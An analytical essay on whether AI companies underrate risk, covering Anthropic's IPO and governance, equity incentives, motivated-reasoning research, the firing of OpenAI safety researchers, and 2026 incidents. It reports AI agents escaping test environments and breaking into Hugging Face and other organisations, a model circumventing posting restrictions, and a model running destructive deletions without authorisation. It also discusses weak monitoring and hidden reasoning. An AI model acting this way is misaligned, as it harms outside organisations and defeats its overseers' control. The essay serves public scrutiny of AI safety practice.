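Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company priced them at $83 each and raised more than $107 billion, including $26 billion from private sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the company's value at the end of the first day at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares that it may still have to issue. Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's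 culture clash* (2026) reports that the value had slipped closer to $1 trillion by 28 November.

The seven founders together own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shareholdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* imply about $20 billion each, so a 1% change in the share price changes each founder's wealth by about $200 million. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The pledge reduces their personal interest in the share price, but founders who plan to do good with the money still have a reason to want the price to rise.

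Anthropic has tried to limit the influence of ordinary investors by dividing its shares into five classes. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes who holds each class and what it allows them to do.

| Class | Holder | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general shareholder matters |
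| N | Mainly business partners | No general votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of independent trustees that is meant to help the company balance profit with its stated mission of developing AI responsibly. Anthropic intends the trust to have five members, none with a financial interest in the company. Because the trust chooses most of the directors, the board should be under less pressure from the share price than an ordinary company's board. In its filing, Anthropic warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests.

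However, the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can overrule it if they act together, and both groups own shares. Before the prospectus became public, Fortune (2026) suggested that a large enough majority of investors could also end the arrangement. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. It acts only through the board, so it has at most an indirect influence on the people who test models and write risk reports.

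Those people also have to judge work that is central to the company's commercial plans. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* describes an amendment in which Anthropic said it may soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated progress. The company warned that its models could then improve faster than it can develop and test safeguards. It admitted that it had not always recognised earlier accelerations right away, and said it did not currently expect to be able to let Claude design new models safely without meaningful human oversight.

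Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed this threshold. When the evidence is ambiguous, its staff have a commercial reason to decide that it has not. The company acknowledged in the amendment that it could be wrong despite this incentive, but those admissions do not show whether the incentive affected the decision itself.

OpenAI was still privately held at the start of December 2026 but was preparing for its own listing. Saini and Wang (2026), in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, report that OpenAI filed confidentially in June and was expected to list by early 2027. The Paypers reports that it was seeking new funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A source told Reuters in October that its annualised revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year) had reached $50 billion. Axios had given a figure close to $70 billion in September,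 so both figures are uncertain.

In September Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. He called even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". If that was the real reason, OpenAI put safety ahead of an early chance to raise money. But share prices were volatile that autumn and other companies were also delaying their listings, so OpenAI may have given up little by waiting.

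### What employees have at stake

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. Employees usually receive it in stages, a process called vesting, and lose any unvested part when they leave. An employee with a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years owns $2 million of it after two years and would give up the other $2 million by resigning. If the company's value doubles, both amounts double, which gives her a stronger reason to stay. Even if she leaves, she still gains when the company does well, because she keeps her vested equity. Khaleej Times expected Anthropic's listing to create thousands of millionaires on paper.

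Money may matter less to senior staff than these sums suggest. In a comment on Kovařík's post, an OpenAI employee guessed that quite a few people there, especially senior ones, were no longer driven by financial gain. He thought they wanted to achieve something great in machine learning, enjoyed writing code, or liked being part of something important, and that highly competent people who cared mainly about money tended to leave after a few years. This is one employee's impression, but if he is right, taking away people's equity would not make them impartial, because someone who hopes to achieve something great by building advanced AI also has a reason to believe it is safe to build.

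Companies can also use equity to keep people quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, declined to sign and estimated that the equity he was giving up was at least 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

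These agreements restricted what former employees said, though they did not directly affect their beliefs. This distorted the public evidence, because people who left over safety had some of the most critical things to say. An outsider who heard few complaints from former staff could not tell whether they had none or had agreed not to voice them.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew worldwide attention, left before any of his equity in the company had vested. He had been there for four months and needed to stay for six, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Coxon pointed out that he therefore had nothing to gain by boosting Anthropic's valuation, though he kept his equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before. Other researchers who quit AI companies over safety had typically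 stayed for years and left with vested equity.

He accused both OpenAI, whose shares he owned, and its competitor of acting irresponsibly, which weakens the suspicion that he was trying to harm the competitor. He also called for more coordination between AI companies and suggested that they might need to temporarily stop improving their models. This would probably reduce the value of his OpenAI equity, so his financial interests ran against what he said.

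Coxon gave up money, which is good evidence that he meant what he said but much weaker evidence that he was right. He says in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors. He was worried about what pressure to win would do later. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

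### How an interest becomes a sincere belief

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda explains how people justify a conclusion they want. They search memory for facts and rules that support it, and stop when the case looks good enough. They feel objective because they have looked at real evidence. They do not notice that if they had wanted a different conclusion, they would have remembered other facts or asked harder questions about the same ones.

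In one of Kunda's own experiments, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a serious disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. Men, who were not at risk according to the article, were about equally convinced whether they drank a lot or a little. The difference among the women also disappeared when Kunda described the disease as mild, so having a habit to defend affected readers' judgement only when the supposed risk to them was serious.

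Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein describe experiments with money at stake in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). They and their colleagues gave pairs of participants the same file from a Texas court case, in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each privately guessed how much a real judge had awarded based on the same file, and said what settlement would be fair. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. Delay cost both sides money, and if they failed to agree, the defendant had to pay an amount based on the judge's award.

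Participants earned a bonus if their guess came within $5,000 of the judge's award, so they had a reason to be accurate. Even so, after reading identical evidence, the plaintiffs guessed on average $14,527 higher than the defendants, a gap of almost half the $30,560 the judge had awarded. Their ideas of a fair settlement were $17,709 higher.

A later version of the experiment tested when the bias arises. Among pairs who learned their roles before reading the file, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of pairs who learned their roles afterwards. This suggests that people interpret evidence differently when they already know which conclusion would benefit them, because the order should have made little difference if participants had merely exaggerated to get a better deal. Employees of an AI company usually know which conclusion would benefit them before they see the results of a safety test.

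Participants who read a description of the bias still made biased predictions, although they expected their opponents to be biased. Asking participants instead to list the weaknesses in their own case reduced the share of failed negotiations from 35% to 4%.

Babcock and Loewenstein also report the effect outside the laboratory, in a survey of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which often argue about pay by pointing to salaries in comparable districts. When asked to name such districts, union presidents chose ones where the average salary was $711 higher than in the ones board presidents chose. The difference was less than 3%, much smaller than in the laboratory. An AI company makes a similar choice when it decides which existing technology or rival model to compare its own model with.

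AI employees have much more to lose from a mistake than the participants did, since a catastrophe would kill them too, but an individual employee's belief has very little influence on whether one happens. If she wrongly concludes that the risk is low, she keeps her job, her colleagues and her equity, while the extra danger is spread across everyone alive. She therefore has little incentive to judge the risk correctly herself, even though she has a strong interest in her company doing so. This applies less to a chief executive or the head of a safety team, whose judgement can change what the company does.

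Another commenter on Kovařík's post thinks AI employees commonly believe that their own company would be the safest winner. This belief looks like the bias in the bargaining experiments. It may be true of one company but not of all of them, just as the plaintiffs and defendants could not all have been right about the judge.

### The dispute over optimism bias

Writers on AI risk also appeal to optimism bias, a supposed general tendency for people to expect good outcomes even when they have no money at stake. In a well-known 1980 study, the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked students to compare their chances of experiencing various events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were more likely than others to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. Since a whole group cannot be safer than its own average, he concluded that the students were too optimistic.

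Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (2011) that perfectly accurate people could produce the same result. Suppose a disease will affect 5 people in 100 and everyone already knows whether they will get it. Asked to rate their risk from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely), the 95 who will stay healthy might answer −1. The other five would have to answer +19 to bring the average to zero, but the scale stops at +3. If they answer +3, the average is −0.8, and the group looks optimistic although nobody has made a mistake. The problem is greatest for rare events, which are the kind that people worried about catastrophe care about.

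A second method has led to a similar dispute. Tali Sharot and colleagues (2011) asked people to estimate their chance of suffering misfortunes, told them the average risk, and asked again. People changed their estimates more when the news was better than they had expected than when it was worse. Punit Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) replied that the analysis used in these experiments could make even simulated rational agents look biased. Neil Garrett and Sharot reran the test in 2017 with changes to address the criticism and still found the effect. In 2022 Jason Burton, Harris and colleagues found the same pattern for events that were neither good nor bad, which optimism cannot explain.

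Part of the laboratory evidence for a general optimism bias is therefore probably a statistical artefact, though researchers still disagree about how much. The bargaining experiments avoid this problem because they compare people who read the same file and differ only in the role researchers assigned them, so a flaw in the answer scale would affect both sides equally. The laboratory evidence that interests distort judgement is therefore stronger than the evidence that people in general are too optimistic.

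Nobody has directly measured how much money changes the risk estimates of people who work at AI companies. Comparing employees with outsiders wouldn't isolate the effect of money, because the two groups differ in other ways too. A good study would instead ask the same employees for their estimates before and after their equity vests or they sell it. Anthropic's listing makes such a study possible, since thousands of its staff can expect to sell shares at known times, but someone would have to collect the first estimates before those sales.

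## How can a company of careful people reach an optimistic judgement?

An AI company's estimate of risk could be far too low even if every employee reported the risk exactly as they saw it and money influenced none of them. Whom the company hires, what work it rewards and which objections change its plans can all lower the estimate. Institutional optimism is a collective judgement that is more favourable than the evidence warrants for reasons like these.

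*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* lists several ways a company of careful people could reach an optimistic judgement. Kovařík doubts that anyone has to plan them, because companies that compete for years tend to keep whatever habits help their profits.

### Who takes the job and who leaves

Imagine the true risk of catastrophe is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. People estimate it honestly but imperfectly, with half guessing too high and half too low. Their estimates have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), so about two-thirds of them fall between 4% and 23%.

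Now suppose that only people who put the risk below 5% will work for an AI company. About 23% of people qualify, and their average estimate is about 3%. Even if the company polled its staff in secret and everyone answered sincerely, the average would be less than a third of the true figure.

The staff average is also a poor guide to the size of the risk. If the true risk were 30%, only about 2% of people would take the job, but their average estimate would still be under 4%. An outsider would learn more from how many people turned the job down, but that number is much harder to find out.

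Some testimony suggests that this kind of selection happens. Before the dismissals of 2026, leogao, the OpenAI employee who commented on Kovařík's post, wrote that selective hiring is "very real". He said that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who care a lot often become very stressed and leave. He guessed that the vast majority of his colleagues did not take the risk of extinction seriously, but he thought that most of them probably didn't take AGI (AI that can do most of what people can) seriously either. He said that most people see their work as just a job and have no strong beliefs about where it is heading. If he is right, many employees have never thought about the risk, rather than having judged it to be low.

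The 5% limit in the example is also too strict. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher, wrote while working at OpenAI that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Hubinger has said much the same while at Anthropic. Some people join an AI company because they are worried and hope to make it safer. According to Nolan, most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, so selection there probably raised the average estimate of the risk at first.

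Growth can weaken a company's culture of caution. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and former staff and others familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remains true to its vision. Leogao described a similar change at OpenAI, which had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there. New recruits brought the habits of Google or Amazon, and he thought it inevitable that the culture would splinter. As it grows, a company founded by worried people therefore tends to become more like the general pool of engineers, excluding those who refuse to apply.

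### What the company rewards and what it hears

Companies promote people whose work is visibly useful. Leogao thinks they have little choice, since a company that ignored usefulness would waste its resources and fail. But he says alignment research gets a huge boost if it also makes models more capable or prevents an embarrassing failure in a product already in use. He suspects this is why so much work described as alignment concerns current models rather than AGI.

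A researcher who makes a chatbot less likely to insult its users can show the improvement within weeks, but one who spends a year studying whether a future model could deceive its monitors may have nothing to show. If the company rewards the first kind of work more, it will gather plenty of evidence about problems it is good at fixing and little about those that could lead to catastrophe, so even an honest summary of that evidence will be too reassuring.

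Kovařík also suggests that information may stay within teams. One team might know that a model can recognise a test, another that the monitoring software misses certain behaviour, and a third that the next model will be far more capable. If seeing a danger requires all three facts and the teams rarely talk, nobody in the company sees it, even though nobody has hidden anything.

Leogao doubts that restricting information matters much. He wrote that OpenAI had not often restricted access to information, and that he didn't think having access made the difference between being worried and not being worried for many people. He agreed that teams in a large company stop talking to each other unless someone works to prevent it. Even when they do talk, he wrote, it often takes a lot of work from people higher up to change what the teams do.

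At least one warning at OpenAI reached top executives. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a republished New York Times report, describes emails that two employees sent them months before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The employees worried that nobody was monitoring the newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees say the company added no security measures. OpenAI said it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

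The executives had the warning in writing, so poor communication between teams cannot explain this case. They may have thought the danger was small, or recognised it and put the schedule first. One correct warning is not enough to show that they judged warnings badly in general, because we would also need to know how many others they received and how many of those were false alarms.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, blames the attack on an internal culture at OpenAI that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also accuses the company of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, which would be recklessness rather than optimism. No court has tested these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson said in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking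 Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has found.

### The rival who would do it anyway

OpenAI staff argue that someone else would build the same systems anyway, according to leogao. This argument can lower a company's estimate of the risk as well as its caution, because employees can satisfy themselves that a system would be more dangerous in a rival's hands without working out how dangerous it is.

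The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Several people who all want what is best for everyone can each take the same action alone. Each estimates the action's value with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The action then happens whenever the most optimistic person approves, even if all the others think it is a mistake.

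If five companies each have a 23% chance of judging the risk acceptable, as in the hiring example, and their judgements are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.77⁵, or about 27%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore about 73%. With ten companies it would be 93%. If at least three of the five had to agree before any could proceed, the chance of going ahead would be only 8%. A vote lowers the chance because pessimistic errors can offset optimistic ones, whereas one company's optimistic error is enough when each can act alone.

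Real AI companies read the same research and hire each other's staff, so their judgements are not independent and they probably make many of the same mistakes. If all five always reached the same judgement, the chance that at least one would go ahead would fall back to 23%. If their judgements partly overlapped, the chance would be between 23% and 73%.

The same arithmetic partly supports the excuse that a rival would go ahead anyway. If one of the five independent companies holds back, there is still a 65% chance that at least one of the other four will go ahead. Each company can therefore be right that someone else probably would, even though all five could avoid the risk by agreeing to stop.

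Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that anyone in this position treat other people's restraint as evidence. If a company is about to do something that four equally well-informed companies have decided against, it has probably made the most optimistic error of the five, just as the winner of an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth. An AI company that considers its rivals reckless or incompetent will find this hard to apply, because it won't trust their judgement much. The unilateralist's curse can also work in the other direction. If any one party can block a project, the most pessimistic one decides, and a worthwhile project may never happen.

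### The cost of objecting alone

An employee who concludes that her company is taking too great a risk faces a similar problem. Kovařík imagines a company that replaces anyone who objects. If she speaks up, someone more compliant takes her job and the company does what it had planned. Every employee might reason this way, so the company could proceed against the wishes of all of them. Kovařík does not think they should comply, since the company loses time and skill when it replaces people, but he considers the coordination problem real.

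A company can lose its pessimists without dismissing them if they feel sidelined or unhappy and leave. Leogao wrote that this was why most worried people left OpenAI, and that the company did not really fire people for caring about extinction. The possible exception was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, Aschenbrenner disputed the allegation and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

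On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* shows that all three had recently expressed alarm in public. Wang had warned against speeding towards recursive self-improvement. Balesni and Korbak wanted AI companies to preserve the written reasoning that many current models produce before they answer, which gives people a way to check on the models. Korbak was also the main technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had let in to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

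The most detailed account is in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, republished from The Wall Street Journal. On 1 September a news site claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, who was helping METR and had drafted a proposal against building models with hidden reasoning. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings at the same hour.

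The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his own proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. They also say nobody gave them a written explanation. Korbak recalled being told only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was actually fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

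Wang, by contrast, was told that she had lost her job for accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. She says she once needed access to the inbox for her work and had tried without success to get that access removed. She also says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

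OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints a statement by the company's research leaders, who say that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and that the investigation found a breach of trust beyond what their public letter described. OpenAI later said that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It has not published details of the other violations. Mowshowitz, who is sceptical of the company, accepts that it may have legal and ethical reasons for withholding them.

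Later reports do little to settle who is right. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They wanted answers by 13 November, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. This has not happened so far. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

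Balesni himself has raised an innocent explanation. He said in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". That would fit institutional optimism better than a plot would. A security team looking for a leak naturally questions people who talk to outsiders, and safety researchers have the most reason to talk to outside safety organisations. The company could therefore lose some of its most worried employees even if nobody wanted to silence them.

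The dismissals may also discourage others from speaking, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties, though he is not a neutral witness and the colleagues have not said so publicly. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong cannot tell how to avoid dismissal, so the safest course is to say less. Their letter therefore asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. If employees do become more guarded, the walls between teams that leogao thought unimportant could begin to matter.

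### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" is the best evidence that AI companies are not full of contented or frightened employees. More than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed it in July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. It called for slowing development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could catch up. Wang, who coined the term "pacing", later counted 1,386 signatures including her own and guessed that this was 8 to 10% of employees at those companies.

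Signing a joint letter is less risky than objecting alone. A company can replace one objector far more easily than several hundred, and each person who signs attracts less attention than someone who resigns or writes to the board. According to Wang, the letter called on the US government to pace AI development. The companies' rivalry would lead one to expect this request, since government pacing would spare each company the fear that a competitor would take its place.

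In September, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, company leaders Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both endorsed pacing. Some signers had also been openly criticising their employers. Before OpenAI fired him, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so.

But signatures are a poor measure of how large employees think the risk is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 3% could easily support a slowdown, so even the staff in the hiring example might have signed. Of the roughly nine in ten employees who did not sign, some presumably think the danger is small, while others may have disliked the proposal, worried about their careers or, as leogao would expect, given the matter little thought.

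## Have AI companies' own safety assessments turned out too low?

Events in 2026 tested several judgements that OpenAI and Anthropic had published or acted on. Both companies trusted the environments where they tested their models too much, and neither noticed promptly when those environments failed. Events have not tested their ratings of catastrophic risk in the same way, because no catastrophe has happened.

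### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July, two days before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three new models, High for cybersecurity but not Critical. The company wrote that Sol could find weaknesses in software but had been "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" in tests. OpenAI also reported that Sol went beyond what users wanted more often than its predecessor, "though absolute rates remain low".

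Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an internal cybersecurity test compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model comparable in scale to Sol that the company never meant to release. Agents running on Sol also took part and copied some private test data to a public page.

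One of OpenAI's definitions of Critical is the ability to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. The attack looks a lot like this, if Hugging Face counts as a hardened target. But the unreleased model, which the system card did not cover, carried out most of the attack, so the attack doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong about Sol. It does show that a company can publish a careful assessment of one model while running a more dangerous one internally.

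Outside testers had reached similar conclusions about Sol. The security company Irregular found that Sol still had limitations against hardened targets. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Sol completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for the previous model. The institute judged Sol capable of attacking at least small, poorly defended networks. Neither organisation sells OpenAI's models, so commercial interest alone is unlikely to explain why the tests gave so little warning.

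The finding about low rates of misbehaviour came from simulations of Sol doing ordinary coding work for OpenAI's staff. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, used an enormous amount of reasoning, ran without the usual safeguards, and faced problems that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

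OpenAI had at least noticed the underlying tendency, but underestimated how far it could go. It wrote in the card that Sol could be "overly persistent", and gave the example of a user who had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol could not find them, it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking.

OpenAI's clearest misjudgements concerned the test environment. Its technical report on the attack traces the problem to May, when an internal team saw an agent exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet from an environment that was supposed to prevent it. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders linked the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that "stopping the evaluation run was not required".

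On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service, OpenAI discovered that they had also taken control of it. The company took the service offline, added protections and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI did not detect them until 19 July. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* how the company learned that it was responsible. When it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials, it heard that they had already been cancelled.

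Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the warnings could have triggered an earlier response. It also says the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, which another team had seen in May. This fits well with Kovařík's suggestion that information stays within teams, which can happen without anyone having a financial motive.

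On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the attack, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The post describes failures that the company's tests had missed but staff had seen while using a model trained to work on its own for long periods. In one case the model was told to share its results only on the company's internal chat, but it got around restrictions to post them on a public website. OpenAI paused access to the model and restored it after adding monitoring. Since then, the company wrote, it had "not observed any serious circumvention of safeguards".

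The reassurance was probably true of the model it described, which seems not to have been the one behind the attack. The model it described had produced a mathematical result that OpenAI announced about two months earlier, but the attacking model only began the relevant training in May or June. Still, the reassurance covered just one closely watched model, and other agents at the company had just spent more than a week circumventing safeguards unobserved.

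### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 past test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models broke into the systems of real organisations in six of those runs, affecting three organisations in total. The tests asked a model to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environment, had left them with access.

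The earliest of these break-ins happened in April. Anthropic had not noticed any of them before it looked, and neither had the two organisations it managed to reach at first. It identified all three incidents on 24 July. In its system card for a new model, Claude Opus 5, dated the same day, Anthropic assessed "overall alignment risk as very low".

The break-ins do not directly contradict that rating, since Opus 5 was not involved and a break-in at a company is far from a catastrophe. But Anthropic based the rating partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low risk, and found that Opus 5 showed no new worrying traits. Fable 5 is a version of the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which had carried out one of the break-ins. Anyone who thinks less of Mythos 5 because of that incident also has reason to re-examine the comparison.

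Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test). Its argument is reasonable, because the exercise required the models to attack something, Anthropic had told them that everything was simulated, and it found no sign that they were pursuing aims of their own.

The argument is weakest for Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked one company in four separate runs. In all four, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Its malicious software ran on 15 real systems, and Anthropic agrees that its behaviour fell short. An unreleased research model, the newest of the three,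 stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic cautiously takes this as a sign that newer models behave better, though it admits that three uncontrolled cases are weak evidence.

The label matters because Anthropic rates alignment risk separately. Its rating of "very low" can stand if the fault lay only in the test environment, but should probably rise if the models were partly at fault. OpenAI took the less favorable view of its own incident, calling it a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

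Anthropic's ratings rose over time. The table starts with Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), and the fuller wording for Opus 5 comes from Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*.

| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | "very low, but not completely negligible" |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "low" in the summary, corrected to "very low" |
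| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | "very low", but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | "low" |

On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to match the rest of the card. The company evidently treats "low" and "very low" as different ratings, so its September rating was an increase. Each rating covers a newer model, so the risk itself may have grown. Repeated increases in the rating of a single model would suggest that the company had started too low.

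A rating can also go out of date quickly. In September Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A low rating for an existing model is compatible with this warning, but it gives little reassurance about the next model.

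Low rates of misbehaviour can also be misleading. Opus 5 tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to reach a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses that Anthropic monitored. The six harmful runs in Anthropic's review were about 0.004% of the total. At that rate, a million similar runs would produce about 43 break-ins.

### What a small incident can show about catastrophe

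The absence of a catastrophe so far is consistent with an estimate that puts the chance of one at one in a million. A break-in that harms a few companies cannot refute such an estimate, but it can show that one of the assumptions behind it was wrong.

Suppose a company thinks a catastrophe requires three things: a model escapes its test environment (1%), it then attempts serious harm (0.1%), and nobody stops it in time (10%). If each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the total is one in a million. An incident then persuades the company that models escape about 20% of the time, and that staff take so long to notice that the last figure should be 50%. The total rises a hundredfold to one in 10,000, which the company could still call "very low".

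This is why verbal ratings are so hard to prove wrong. The incidents also provide the least evidence about the most important step in the example, which is whether an escaped model would attempt serious harm. OpenAI's agents did real damage while trying to pass a test. They did not try to cause a disaster, but that does not prove a more capable model never would.

Confidence in a particular safeguard should fall much faster. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a test environment fails only once in 1,000 tests, and think there is a 10% chance that it fails once in five. If it fails on the first test, they should now be about 96% sure that it is the unreliable kind. One failure is enough to reverse their view because a reliable environment would so rarely fail. OpenAI had two such failures, in May and June, before it resumed testing in July, although its engineers could reasonably have hoped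 that their repairs had made a difference.

We can learn much less from a clean record. Häggström grants that company testing seems to have worked, in that no released model had caused a society-scale disaster by August 2025, but he thinks this was mostly because models were not yet capable enough to seriously challenge the tests. He also sees the testing as circular, because the results are trustworthy only if the model isn't deceiving its testers, which is part of what the tests are supposed to establish.

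### Why the known cases are not a random sample

The incidents in the news are not enough to calculate how often company assessments fail. Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. If Hugging Face had not noticed, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover the attack, and Anthropic might not have searched its records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Outsiders can examine only a few of these in comparable detail.

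Companies that search more thoroughly for incidents also find more. If two companies have each had six break-ins, one that reviews all its records will report six, while one that reviews a random tenth has about a 53% chance of finding none (0.9⁶). The second company would look safer only because it checked fewer records. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. This would make such comparisons fairer.

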